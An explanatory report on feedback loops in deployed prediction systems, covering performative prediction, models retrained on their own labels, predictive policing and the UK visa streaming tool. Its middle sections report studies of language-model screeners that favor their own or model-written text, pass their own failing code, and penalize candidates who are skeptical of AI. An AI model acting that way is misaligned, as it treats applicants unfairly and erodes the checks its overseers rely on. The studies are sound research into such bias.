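Thresholds are a more common difficulty. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the data jump when a prediction crosses a threshold, so no finite sensitivity describes the response. The radiotherapy model settles after one retraining despite its threshold, but some others never do. Suppose patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack without a drug and a 20% risk with it, and doctors prescribe it when the predicted risk exceeds 30%. A model that predicts 40% leads doctors to treat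 everyone, and the risk falls to 20%. The retrained model predicts 20%, the doctors stop treating, and the risk returns to 40%. Each version is wrong by 20 points as soon as it goes into use, so retraining does not hide the model's influence.

A more sophisticated method can hide even this. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an operator can efficiently find calibrated predictions however abruptly outcomes respond to them. The operator runs an algorithm that corrects its predictions as outcomes arrive, then picks at random from the resulting series of models for each new case. With the heart drug, for example, the operator could give half the patients a predicted risk of 30% and the other half 30.1%. If doctors treat only the second half, the average risk is 30%, as predicted, although the tiny difference in score decided every patient's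 treatment. A calibration check that groups similar scores, as they usually do, would find nothing wrong. Perdomo notes that someone who looked only at the data might conclude that the predictor had no influence.

### Well-fitted models that are far from the best

A stable model may be less accurate than it could be. In the bank example, the squared error would be lowest if the bank predicted 83% and 17%. About 77% and 23% would then repay, so these predictions are miscalibrated, but their exaggeration pushes both groups toward outcomes that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of influence steering. A miscalibrated model may therefore have more influence than a calibrated one, and a bank that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to prefer the miscalibrated model.

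When predictions have little effect on the data, a stable model is close to the most accurate one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that the distance between the two models' parameters is at most proportional to ε, which measures the strength of this effect. For strong effects, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the only stable model has the largest error of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

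Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that this can happen even if predictions are calibrated for every subgroup an auditor could define. For example, suppose a bank predicts that every borrower has a 50% chance of repaying and offers them all mediocre terms, and half the borrowers in every subgroup repay. The predictions are perfectly calibrated but do not distinguish between borrowers. If the bank had predicted 90% for everyone and offered terms to match, 95% might have repaid, and its average squared error would have been 0.05 instead of 0.25.

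The bank would not discover this from its own records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. An operator can test for stability by refitting the model to current data and checking whether it changes. To find out whether another model would do better, the operator generally has to deploy that model, because current data do not show how people would respond.

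None of these examples allows for changes in people's trust. The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cites work by Góis and colleagues (2024) in which people trust a model less after it makes inaccurate predictions, which changes its effect on them. If accurate predictions likewise increase trust, retraining a model to restore its calibration could also increase its influence. A calibration check would not distinguish this model from one whose users never change how closely they follow its predictions.

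### Models that match the rates in their training data

Calibration in a different sense can limit how far feedback distorts a model. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study models that learn partly from their own output. For example, some people use an image-tagging model to label the photos they post online, and the developer later trains the next version on those labeled photos.

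Suppose a set of photos shows women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the most likely label will call all of them nurses, and its labels will raise the share of nurses in the next training set. A model that *samples* will call a random two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, which keeps the proportions the same. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if its models reproduce the rate of a chosen feature in their training data to within an error δ.

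In their setup, each round adds m examples with human labels and k with the current model's labels to the data. They prove that the model's rate can never differ from the original human rate by more than:

(m + k)/m × δ

The human labels limit how far the distortion can grow. In the long run, a share k/(m + k) of the data carries the distortion that has already built up, and each new model adds at most δ. If b is the largest distortion that can persist, then b = b × k/(m + k) + δ, so b = δ(m + k)/m. With a δ of 2 points and 80% of new labels from the model, the share of nurses could rise by at most 10 points, from 67% to 77%. For the model that calls everyone a nurse, δ is 33 points, so the formula gives no useful limit.

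The result assumes that δ does not grow with the dataset, that the kinds of photos people post never change, and that people who label photos themselves keep labeling them the same way. The last assumption would fail if people began to follow the model's labels when deciding who looks like a nurse.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the prediction in three settings. In the first, they trained an image classifier on small synthetic pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, its share of "dog" labels had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The classifier also became more accurate because it had more data. It picks the most likely label instead of sampling, but earlier research had found that classifiers fitted almost perfectly to their training data often label uncertain inputs as if they were sampling.

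The second test used photos of everyday activities, and the results were much worse. In the activities the researchers tracked, people had labeled 70% of the subjects as female. The first model already labeled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model and 95% when half did. In activities where most subjects were male, the share labeled male rose.

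In the third test, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences and then trained on its own completions. It can generate text by sampling from the likely next words or by *beam search*, which looks for the most probable whole sentence. Repetitive completions tended to contain many quotation marks, so Taori and Hashimoto counted these. After 13 rounds, the average count had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which was more than their formula predicted. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can give too low a value.

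Feedback did not always make the text worse. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, because the beam-search model started out less toxic than its training data. Taori and Hashimoto also made the beam-search model behave more like a sampler by training it five times as long, until it nearly memorized its data. This reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

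Ordinary calibration compares a model's scores with outcomes, while consistent calibration compares the labels it gives with the labels in its training data. A model that gives every healthcare worker a two-thirds chance of being a nurse has perfectly calibrated scores, but if it then labels them all as nurses, it is not consistently calibrated. The sampling model is consistently calibrated, but it labels only 56% of the photos correctly, compared with 67% for the model that calls everyone a nurse. The sampling model would also preserve any mistakes in its training data, just as retraining the radiotherapy model on a distorted record would preserve the distortion.

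The formula also shows how the model's reach, its share k/(m + k) of new labels, affects the risk of distortion. The limit equals δ divided by one minus the reach, so it is 2δ when the model labels half of new photos, 5δ at 80% and 20δ at 95%. But for a perfect sampler, δ is zero, so the limit stays at zero. Even if such a model went from labeling half of new photos to labeling 95% of them, two thirds of the healthcare workers in the data would still be nurses.

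## Language models that prefer text they wrote themselves

A fairness metric can compare any two groups, including groups defined by who wrote a text. Suppose a language model screens job applications, and some applicants used the same model to write theirs. An auditor can compare the selection rate for the model's own text with the rate for text from other sources. A gap may indicate *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate text it generated above equivalent text from other sources. The gap also gives applicants a reason to write with the model that screens them, so it could start an influence loop.

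### The résumé experiment

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for self-preference using 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer.com, a résumé-building website. Jobseekers in 24 occupations wrote them before language models came into wide use. The researchers removed the summary from each résumé and had nine models each write a new one from the rest of the document. Each model then acted as a screener, comparing its own summary with the candidate's, shown in random order, and picking the one it rated stronger. Three of the models also compared their summaries with each other's.

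Both summaries describe the same person, so the test does not require knowing how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Xu and colleagues adapted two fairness criteria to it. Statistical parity, the requirement of equal selection rates, becomes a comparison by source:

self-preference = P(selected | the screener's own text) − P(selected | text from another source)

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among high-quality texts. "Merit" here means how well a summary presents the candidate, not how well the candidate would do the job. Because the screener picks exactly one summary from each pair, a self-preference of 80 percentage points means it picked its own 90% of the time.

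Eight of the nine models favored their own summaries over the candidates', by 26 to 98 points. Some of this may be because the models write better, so Xu and colleagues used a regression to adjust for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. After the adjustment, self-preference was 67 to 82 points for six models, with GPT-4o the highest. It was 28 points for Mistral-7B, 12 for LLaMA 3.2-3B and absent for LLaMA 3.2-1B, the smallest model.

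They also recruited 18 people, who each judged 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even where people preferred the candidate's. This check is small. The regression is also limited because it estimates what a model would choose if both summaries had identical measured features, and few real pairs may be that similar.

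Many applicants ask a model to polish their own words instead of starting again. Xu and colleagues tested this and found that self-preference remained but was generally weaker. Their regression results imply a self-preference of 47 to 69 points for the same six models.

To estimate the effect on hiring, they simulated shortlists. Each pool contained two versions of five applications, one with the candidate's own summary and one with the screener's, and the screener chose four of the ten for interview. Without self-preference, an average of two of the four would have model-written summaries. The versions with model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

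An advantage of 40% would give model-written résumés about 2.3 of the four places. The impact ratio for human-written résumés would be 1/1.4, or 0.71, which is below the four-fifths benchmark. The true ratio could be lower, because Xu and colleagues elsewhere use "more likely" to describe differences in percentage points.

The screeners received only the summaries, without the rest of the résumé or a job advertisement. An employer's screener would usually have both, and might give the summary much less weight.

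### Preference for a model's own text or for any model's text

A screener that prefers its own summary to a human's may favor text written by language models in general. Comparisons between models can distinguish this from a preference for its own text. The table shows how strongly each screener favored its own summaries over another model's, in percentage points. The adjusted figures come from the regression.

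| Screener | Other writer | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 69 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 45 | 5 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | GPT-4o | 1.6 | −3 (not significant) |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7 | 2 (not significant) |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to GPT-4o's, which looks more like a shared preference than self-preference. After adjustment, only DeepSeek-V3 clearly favored its own text. When Xu and colleagues used human judgments of quality instead, none of the three models showed statistically significant self-preference against another model, but the estimates were very imprecise. LLaMA's preference for its own text over GPT-4o's was 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

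A larger set of comparisons also suggests that models share a taste for model-written text. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same items. The published version used five models both to write descriptions and to choose between them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used this design to measure how much more often a model chose its own text over the human version than it chose other models' text over the human version.

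For product descriptions, the average rates were 78.8% for a model's own text and 77.5% for other models' text. Across products, research abstracts and films, the difference was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A difference of 5 points would very probably have shown up in the data, but one of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected. The models' shared preference for model-written text was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time.

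Żatuchin found a difference of 15 points in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model. But a passage written by a model repeats claims that model would make anyway, so favoring it may reflect agreement with its content. This is less of a concern when two summaries describe the same candidate.

### Newer models

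Xu and colleagues tested no models newer than December 2024. The closest follow-up is *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026). In that study, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. The nine included Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

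When the evaluators saw only the cover letter, they favored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash most, scoring them 0.45 points above the average for the same candidates. They scored letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 0.53 points below that average. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

Self-preference was also small with the CV present. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. The difference was 0.19 points for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and almost exactly zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. These differences partly reflect how highly evaluators in general rated the letters. The nine evaluators together rated GPT-5-mini's letters 0.12 points above average, so its own rating was only 0.07 points more favorable than the group's.

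Small differences in score can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues gave the stronger half of the candidates letters from one model and the weaker half letters from another. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates had letters from Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones had letters from DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the roughly two who fell out when everyone's letters came from the same model.

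These results suggest that the shortlisting advantage of 23% to 60% is too high for a screener that reads whole applications. They cannot replace that estimate, because the audit included no human-written letters and paired CVs with jobs the candidates had not applied for.

Outside hiring, newer models still sometimes favor their own work even when the standard is objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models whether code passed tests that a computer could check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, though such errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. For the two Claude 4.5 models, the ratio was about 1.7 to 1.8. When the models checked whether a text followed instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1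 and few were statistically significant.

In tests on smaller and open models, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a model compared two answers than when it judged each separately. An employer that scores applications one at a time may therefore see less self-preference than Xu and colleagues found with pairs. A majority vote of five models from different developers reduced self-preference further but did not eliminate it.

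### Whether models recognize their own writing

Xu and colleagues suggest that self-preference arises partly from *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. The idea comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. Given two texts, the three models they tested could identify their own more than half the time. Further training made this ability almost perfect. When they trained models to be better or worse at it, self-preference rose or fell roughly in proportion.

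*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity in a Llama 3 model linked to recognizing its own text. By adjusting this pattern, they could make the model claim or deny that it had written a given text.

Other studies have found little self-recognition. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models systematically failed to identify their own output. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick from two answers either the one they had written or the one they preferred. The overall pattern of responses was similar for both questions. A model that seems to recognize its own text may be choosing the answer it considers best.

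A model could also prefer its own text because the wording is familiar, without recognizing the text as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured each text's *perplexity*, which is how unexpected its wording is to a model. Models favored text with low perplexity whether or not they had written it, and their own text tended to have low perplexity. Familiarity could also explain why models share preferences, if similar training data makes similar wording familiar to them. In the cover-letter audit, measurable features of style explained nearly as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did. When evaluators saw only the letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement more than any other measured feature.

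A model may also choose its own bad answer because it cannot tell good answers from bad ones on that question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the model's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. On open-ended instructions, Llama 3.1-8B gave its own worse answer a 39% chance of winning, only 7 percentage points more than it gave another model's worse answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

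The effect reversed for GPT-4 on news summaries, the kind of task that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. In other cases, some self-preference remained after the control, including 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B on a multiple-choice knowledge test. A similar problem may affect the result for GPT-5, since a model that misses a bug when writing code may miss it again when checking.

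Xu and colleagues also tested two remedies aimed at self-recognition. In the first, they told the screeners to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote each résumé and focus only on the quality of the content. Self-preference against human text fell from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 79 to 30 for LLaMA 3.3-70B. The drop is consistent with self-recognition, but the instruction may also have made the screeners pay less attention to style.

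The second remedy was a majority vote among the screener and two small LLaMA models that had little or no self-preference. This reduced self-preference to 30 points for GPT-4o, 29 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for LLaMA 3.3-70B. But two voters choosing at random would have halved it, to 41, 36 and about 40 points respectively, which accounts for most of the reduction. If the small models chose almost at random, the panel would also be worse at recognizing a good résumé.

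### What would close the loop

Self-preference makes a model's text more successful, but an influence loop also requires that success to increase the model's later influence. Suppose that 30% of applicants use a model whose résumés are 1.4 times as likely to be shortlisted. Suppose also that each new cohort copies the shortlist, so that the share of applicants who use the model equals its share of the previous shortlist. If u is the current share, then:

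next share = 1.4u / (1.4u + 1 − u)

| Cohort | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants using the model (%) | 30 | 37.5 | 46 | 54 |
| The same, if nobody copies the shortlist (%) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Impact ratio for other résumés | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The ratio reveals the advantage that could drive the growth, but it stays the same whether or not use grows.

The copying step is an assumption. Xu and colleagues suggest that the style of a dominant model could become "locked in" over repeated rounds of hiring, but they did not follow applicants over time. Applicants rarely know which model an employer uses or how successful candidates wrote their résumés. If a tenth of each cohort copied the shortlist and the rest kept to the old pattern, model use would rise from 30% to just 30.75% in the first round. Model use could also grow without a feedback loop, because writing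 with a model saves time.

Whether a particular model gains also depends on which models' text it favors. If screening models favor all model-written text about equally, applicants can get the same advantage from any model. Applicants would then use language models more, but the screening model's share of the writing might not grow. They would have a reason to choose that model over its rivals only if it preferred its own text, and the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that models prefer model-written text in general.

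In the example, full copying increases the model's influence on how people write applications. By the fourth cohort, the share of applicants using it is 24 percentage points higher than it would have been without copying. Even so, the model's influence on who gets shortlisted grows only slightly before it declines. Model users' share of the shortlist exceeds their share of applicants by 7.5 points in the first cohort and by a maximum of about 8.4 points when use is near 46%. This difference then shrinks, and it would disappear if everyone used the model, because there would be no other text to disfavor.

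The model's influence on selection would keep growing only if something else changed. An employer might let the model make more decisions once applications look too similar for recruiters to tell apart. A developer might also train later versions on text that model judges rate highly, which would add the kind of selection in training discussed earlier.

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, propose another route, through the people a screener selects. They rewrote the self-introductions in 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI while keeping the qualifications the same. All seven models they tested preferred candidates who trusted AI to those who emphasized checking its work. The trusting candidates' share of wins in these comparisons exceeded their share of losses by 42 to 81 percentage points. They did not consistently beat candidates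 who used AI without expressing a view, so the clearest pattern was a penalty for skeptics.

They then simulated company boards whose members shared one of these attitudes. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of flawed proposals, compared with 14.9% for skeptical boards. Trusting boards also approved proposals to delegate decisions to AI about 16 points more often than ordinary proposals, while skeptical boards approved them about 5 points less often. If screeners filled real boards with people who trusted AI, those boards might give AI more decisions, including hiring. But the simulated board members were language models instructed to trust or distrust AI, and nobody has shown that a hiring screen changes a real board this way.

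### When it becomes a demographic disparity

A preference for text written with a particular model creates a demographic disparity when groups use that model at different rates. Suppose an employer shortlists 35% of applicants who use the model and 25% of those who don't, a ratio of 1.4. If 45% of both group A and group B use it, the employer shortlists 29.5% of each group, and the impact ratio is 1. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B use it, the employer shortlists 31% of group A and 28% of group B, and the impact ratio is 0.90.

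That ratio would still pass the four-fifths test. Even if everyone in group A used the model, the ratio would fall below 0.80 only if fewer than 30% of group B did. A demographic audit can therefore miss a strong preference for certain text. An auditor can test for the preference directly by running different versions of the same applications through the screener.

Xu and colleagues warn that access to the favored models may differ between socioeconomic or linguistic groups, but they did not measure whether it does. Pagan and colleagues argue that applicants who cannot pay for a model have to rely on the small, free ones whose letters did worst in their audit. This probably overstates the problem, since some of the stronger models are also free. Pagan and colleagues also note that these applicants are more likely to be socioeconomically disadvantaged, but do not neatly match any group that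 employment discrimination law protects.

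## When growing influence and group disparity occur together

A system's influence and its group disparity can each grow or stay the same, which gives four combinations. Disparity in this table means the gap between groups in the system's own decisions.

| | Disparity steady | Disparity growing |
|---|---|---|
| Influence steady | A screen that learns only from the people it accepts, and keeps rejecting the same qualified applicants | Patrol software that allocates a fixed number of patrols and sends more and more of them to one area (arguable) |
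| Influence growing | A hiring screen that spreads to more jobs with the same selection rates | The UK's visa-screening tool, if the allegations about it are correct |

### A steady gap that spreads

The hiring screen in the earlier model of growing reach accepts 60% of applicants from group A and 48% from group B in every round, so its own impact ratio stays at 0.80. The employer's overall ratio also depends on how often recruiters accept the remaining applicants from each group. If recruiters accept 54% of both groups, each percentage point of reach the screen gains raises the employer's acceptance rate for group A by 0.06 percentage points and lowers its rate for group B by the same amount.

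| Reach of the screen (%) | 10 | 20.7 | 39.2 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer accepts from group A (%) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 59.7 |
| Employer accepts from group B (%) | 53.4 | 52.8 | 51.6 | 48.3 |
| Employer's impact ratio | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The employer-wide ratio therefore changes as the screen's reach grows, unlike the ratio for the screen alone. But an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would not flag it, since it is still above 0.80 when the screen handles 95% of applications.

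It is also an unreliable sign of growth, because it depends on the recruiters:

employer's gap = recruiters' gap + reach × (screen's gap − recruiters' gap)

If recruiters accept 60% of group A and only 36% of group B, the same growth in the screen's reach, from 10% to 39%, raises the employer's ratio from 0.62 to 0.68. If recruiters' rates already match the screen's, the ratio stays at 0.80, even if the screen picks quite different people within each group. The ratio can also fall while reach stays at 10%, and would drop from 0.98 to 0.92 if recruiters' own acceptance rate for group B fell from 54% to 50.3%. An auditor needs separate figures for the screen and the recruiters to tell these cases apart.

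### Patrol software that learns from its own patrols

Police departments use predictive policing software to forecast where crime will occur and decide where to send patrols. The incidents that officers discover on patrol then enter the records used for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple urn model to show how this process can reinforce itself.

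One officer covers two areas, North and South. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, labeled with the area where it happened. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area on the label. If the officer discovers an incident there, another ball with that label goes into the urn.

Even if crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols may not end up evenly split. When the urn starts with one ball for each area, North's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. A few early discoveries in North make further patrols there more likely, and those patrols produce more discoveries. If the officer instead chose an area by coin toss each day, he or she would learn that crime is equally common in both.

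Now suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of finding an incident in North and an 11% chance in South. If x is North's share of the balls, its share of new balls is on average:

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

This comes to 47.6% when x is 50%, and 45.2% when x is 47.6%. It is below x whenever x is between 0% and 100%, so new incidents keep pulling North's share down, and in the limit every patrol goes to South. Ensign and colleagues hold that patrols should be allocated in proportion to crime, which would give North 47.6% of them.

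The urn can take a very long time to approach this limit, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up and the drift is extremely slow when the rates are this close. Leaving chance aside, South's record would have to grow about 31 billion times over before an even split became a 90% share for South. The result matters in practice only if the areas differ more or if old records lose their weight. Old records do lose weight in PredPol, the best-known product of this kind, so Ensign and colleagues made each ball disappear with a 1% chance per round in their simulations. They used data from two neighborhoods in Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The simulations converged on sending all patrols to the busier neighborhood, which should have received 56.7% of them.

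Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer happens to be, and these reports pull the split back toward the true rates. Let w be the weight of reports in the records and 1 − w the weight of discoveries. Each day adds, on average:

* 0.10 × ((1 − w)x + w) to North's record
* 0.11 × ((1 − w)(1 − x) + w) to South's record

The split settles where North's share of these additions equals x.

| Weight of residents' reports (%) | 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
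|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's long-run share of patrols (%) | 0 | 29 | 43 | 46 | 48 |

A modest weight on reports removes most of the error here, but only ignoring discoveries altogether removes all of it. The error is larger when the areas differ more. With rates of 10% and 20% and reports at half weight, North's share settles at 27% instead of the correct 33%. Forecasts are also more useful when areas differ, so the error is larger where a department has more reason to use the software.

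Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents before they reach the software. The department keeps each one with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. Suppose North gets 90% of patrols. Over 1,000 days, the officer spends 900 days in North and finds about 90 incidents, and spends 100 days in South and finds about 11, which makes North look eight times as bad. Keeping 10% of North's incidents and 90% of South's leaves 9 and 9.9, which is the correct ratio of 10 to 11. A department can do this without changing the software. When Ensign and colleagues ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol itself, its forecasts fluctuated wildly between runs without filtering, but with filtering they varied around the correct split, although they were still noisy.

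Filtering corrects for where officers go but not for what they record there. If officers in South write up offenses they would ignore in North, the filtered records will still make South look worse. Ensign and colleagues concede that their remedy may fail if discoveries and reports do not track actual crime, and they cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

An error about areas becomes a group disparity when the groups mostly live in different areas. Suppose North and South have equal populations, and 80% of group A lives in North while 80% of group B lives in South. With the correct split of patrols, 49% of group A and 51% of group B live in the patrolled area on an average day. If every patrol goes to South, the result is a disparity loop, and the figures are 20% and 80%.

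Whether this is also an influence loop depends on the baseline. The software allocates every patrol from the first day, so its reach cannot grow. But compared with allocating patrols in proportion to crime, the software can start by redirecting none and end by redirecting 48 in every 100. Its past decisions cause this increase through the records, and filtering the records would prevent it, so all three conditions for an influence loop hold on this baseline. If the baseline is instead a police chief who would have sent every patrol to South from the start, the software's influence shrinks to zero.

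A growing share of the software's data also comes from patrols it directed. The two Oakland neighborhoods started with 988 incidents on record, and patrols added about three a day. If the software kept all past data, its own patrols would account for over half of the record after a year. In Ensign and colleagues' simulation, PredPol trained on only the previous 180 days, so after six months every discovered incident in its data came from a patrol it had directed. This share measures the software's exposure to feedback, not its influence. The filtered version also learns from patrols it directed, but its forecasts stay near the correct split between the neighborhoods.

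### Trials of patrol software

The most direct field evidence on disparity comes from Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analyzed arrests from a randomized trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. The map came from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which.

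The ethnic mix of arrests across the divisions did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days (p = 0.70). In Southwest Division, black people made up 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Within the target areas, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days, after an adjustment for unequal numbers of days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing areas with more crime, since arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The ethnic mix within the target areas did not differ significantly either, but the numbers were too small to rule out a moderate difference. In Southwest, black people made up 71 of 102 of these arrests on analyst days (70%) and 158 of 208 on algorithm days (76%).

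The trial is reasonable evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more skewed than analysts' maps did. It does not show whether arrests were already skewed, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not test the loop in the urn model. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report, and not from arrests or drug offenses that officers discover. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department switches to such data.

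The design would also have hidden a feedback loop, because Monday's patrols affect the records that both the algorithm and the analyst use to draw Tuesday's map. An effect that built up over months would have appeared on both the algorithm's days and the analyst's days, so comparing them would have canceled it out. Detecting it would have required separate areas, each with its own records and one method used throughout.

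Police departments have also expanded their use of such software after seeing its apparent results. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* describes Atlanta's 2013 pilot of PredPol in two zones. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones while it rose in the others, and the department expanded the software to the whole city. This was an influence loop if the department would not have expanded the software without those figures. The figures were weak grounds for expansion, because the pilot was not randomized and crime might have fallen there anyway. A randomized trial of another forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

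The best results came from a 2015 paper by Brantingham, Mohler and others on trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England. The R Street Institute points out that several of the paper's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

### The UK visa tool

From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool" that rated each one green, amber or red for risk. An officer then decided whether to grant the visa. Campaigners alleged that the ratings led to refusals and that the refusals led to worse ratings for the same nationalities. If so, the record of refusals would have both widened the disparity between nationalities and increased the tool's effect on who got a visa.

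The tool's reach grew. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), reported in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) that the Croydon office adopted it in early 2015 and the Istanbul office in August 2016. A later ICIBI report, *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, found that every application had gone through the tool since early 2018, and the Home Office received 3.3 million applications that year. But this growth looks more like the result of an outside mandate than of an influence loop. In its business plan for 2016–2020, the department already expected that rating all applications would cut costs, and neither inspection suggests that the tool spread because of its record.

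*Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) gives the fullest account of the alleged loop. The Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities and automatically gave applicants of those nationalities a red rating. A nationality could be listed because of a high number of "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as visa overstays and unauthorised work. Officers refused red applications far more often than green ones, so listing a nationality could lead to the refusals that kept it on the list.

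A hypothetical example shows how such a list could keep a nationality on it indefinitely. Suppose officers refuse 10% of applications from a nationality that is not on the list and 50% from one that is. The list includes any nationality with adverse events in more than 30% of last year's cases, and refusals count as adverse events. A forgery scandal raises one nationality's figure to 35% for a single year, which puts it on the list. The next year officers refuse 50% of its applicants, which keeps it on the list for another year, and the cycle repeats. If only actual breaches of visa conditions counted, the nationality would leave the list a year after the scandal. In this example, the disparity becomes permanent after one jump but does not widen every year.

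The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal nonprofit. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), written by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of JCWI's barristers, lists the feedback loop as a reason the tool was legally irrational, alongside claims of race discrimination and confirmation bias. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but suspended it from August 7, 2020, before any hearing. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* describes the case as the first successful judicial review of a UK government algorithm. The challenge ended the tool's use, but no court ruled on whether the loop existed.

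The official inspections confirm part of the mechanism. ICIBI reported that the tool scored an applicant's nationality, along with data on "immigration harm" by particular applicant groups over the previous 12 months, and that the Home Office updated these data every quarter. Past events could therefore change the ratings of later applicants from the same country. It is less clear whether refusals were among those events. Internal guidance from October 2017 listed "Previous Refusals" as a standard component of the ratings. This could mean a nationality's refusal rate, or only that the applicant had been refused before, which would not affect other applicants' ratings.

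Actuaries Digital's *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop*, citing a book by Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson, also reports that updates to the tool counted negative decisions as breaches. EIN, an immigration law website, reported that Chai Patel of JCWI called the bias "self-amplifying" for the same reason. These accounts agree, but they may all derive from the documents in the lawsuit. None gives a figure for how far refusals moved any nationality's score.

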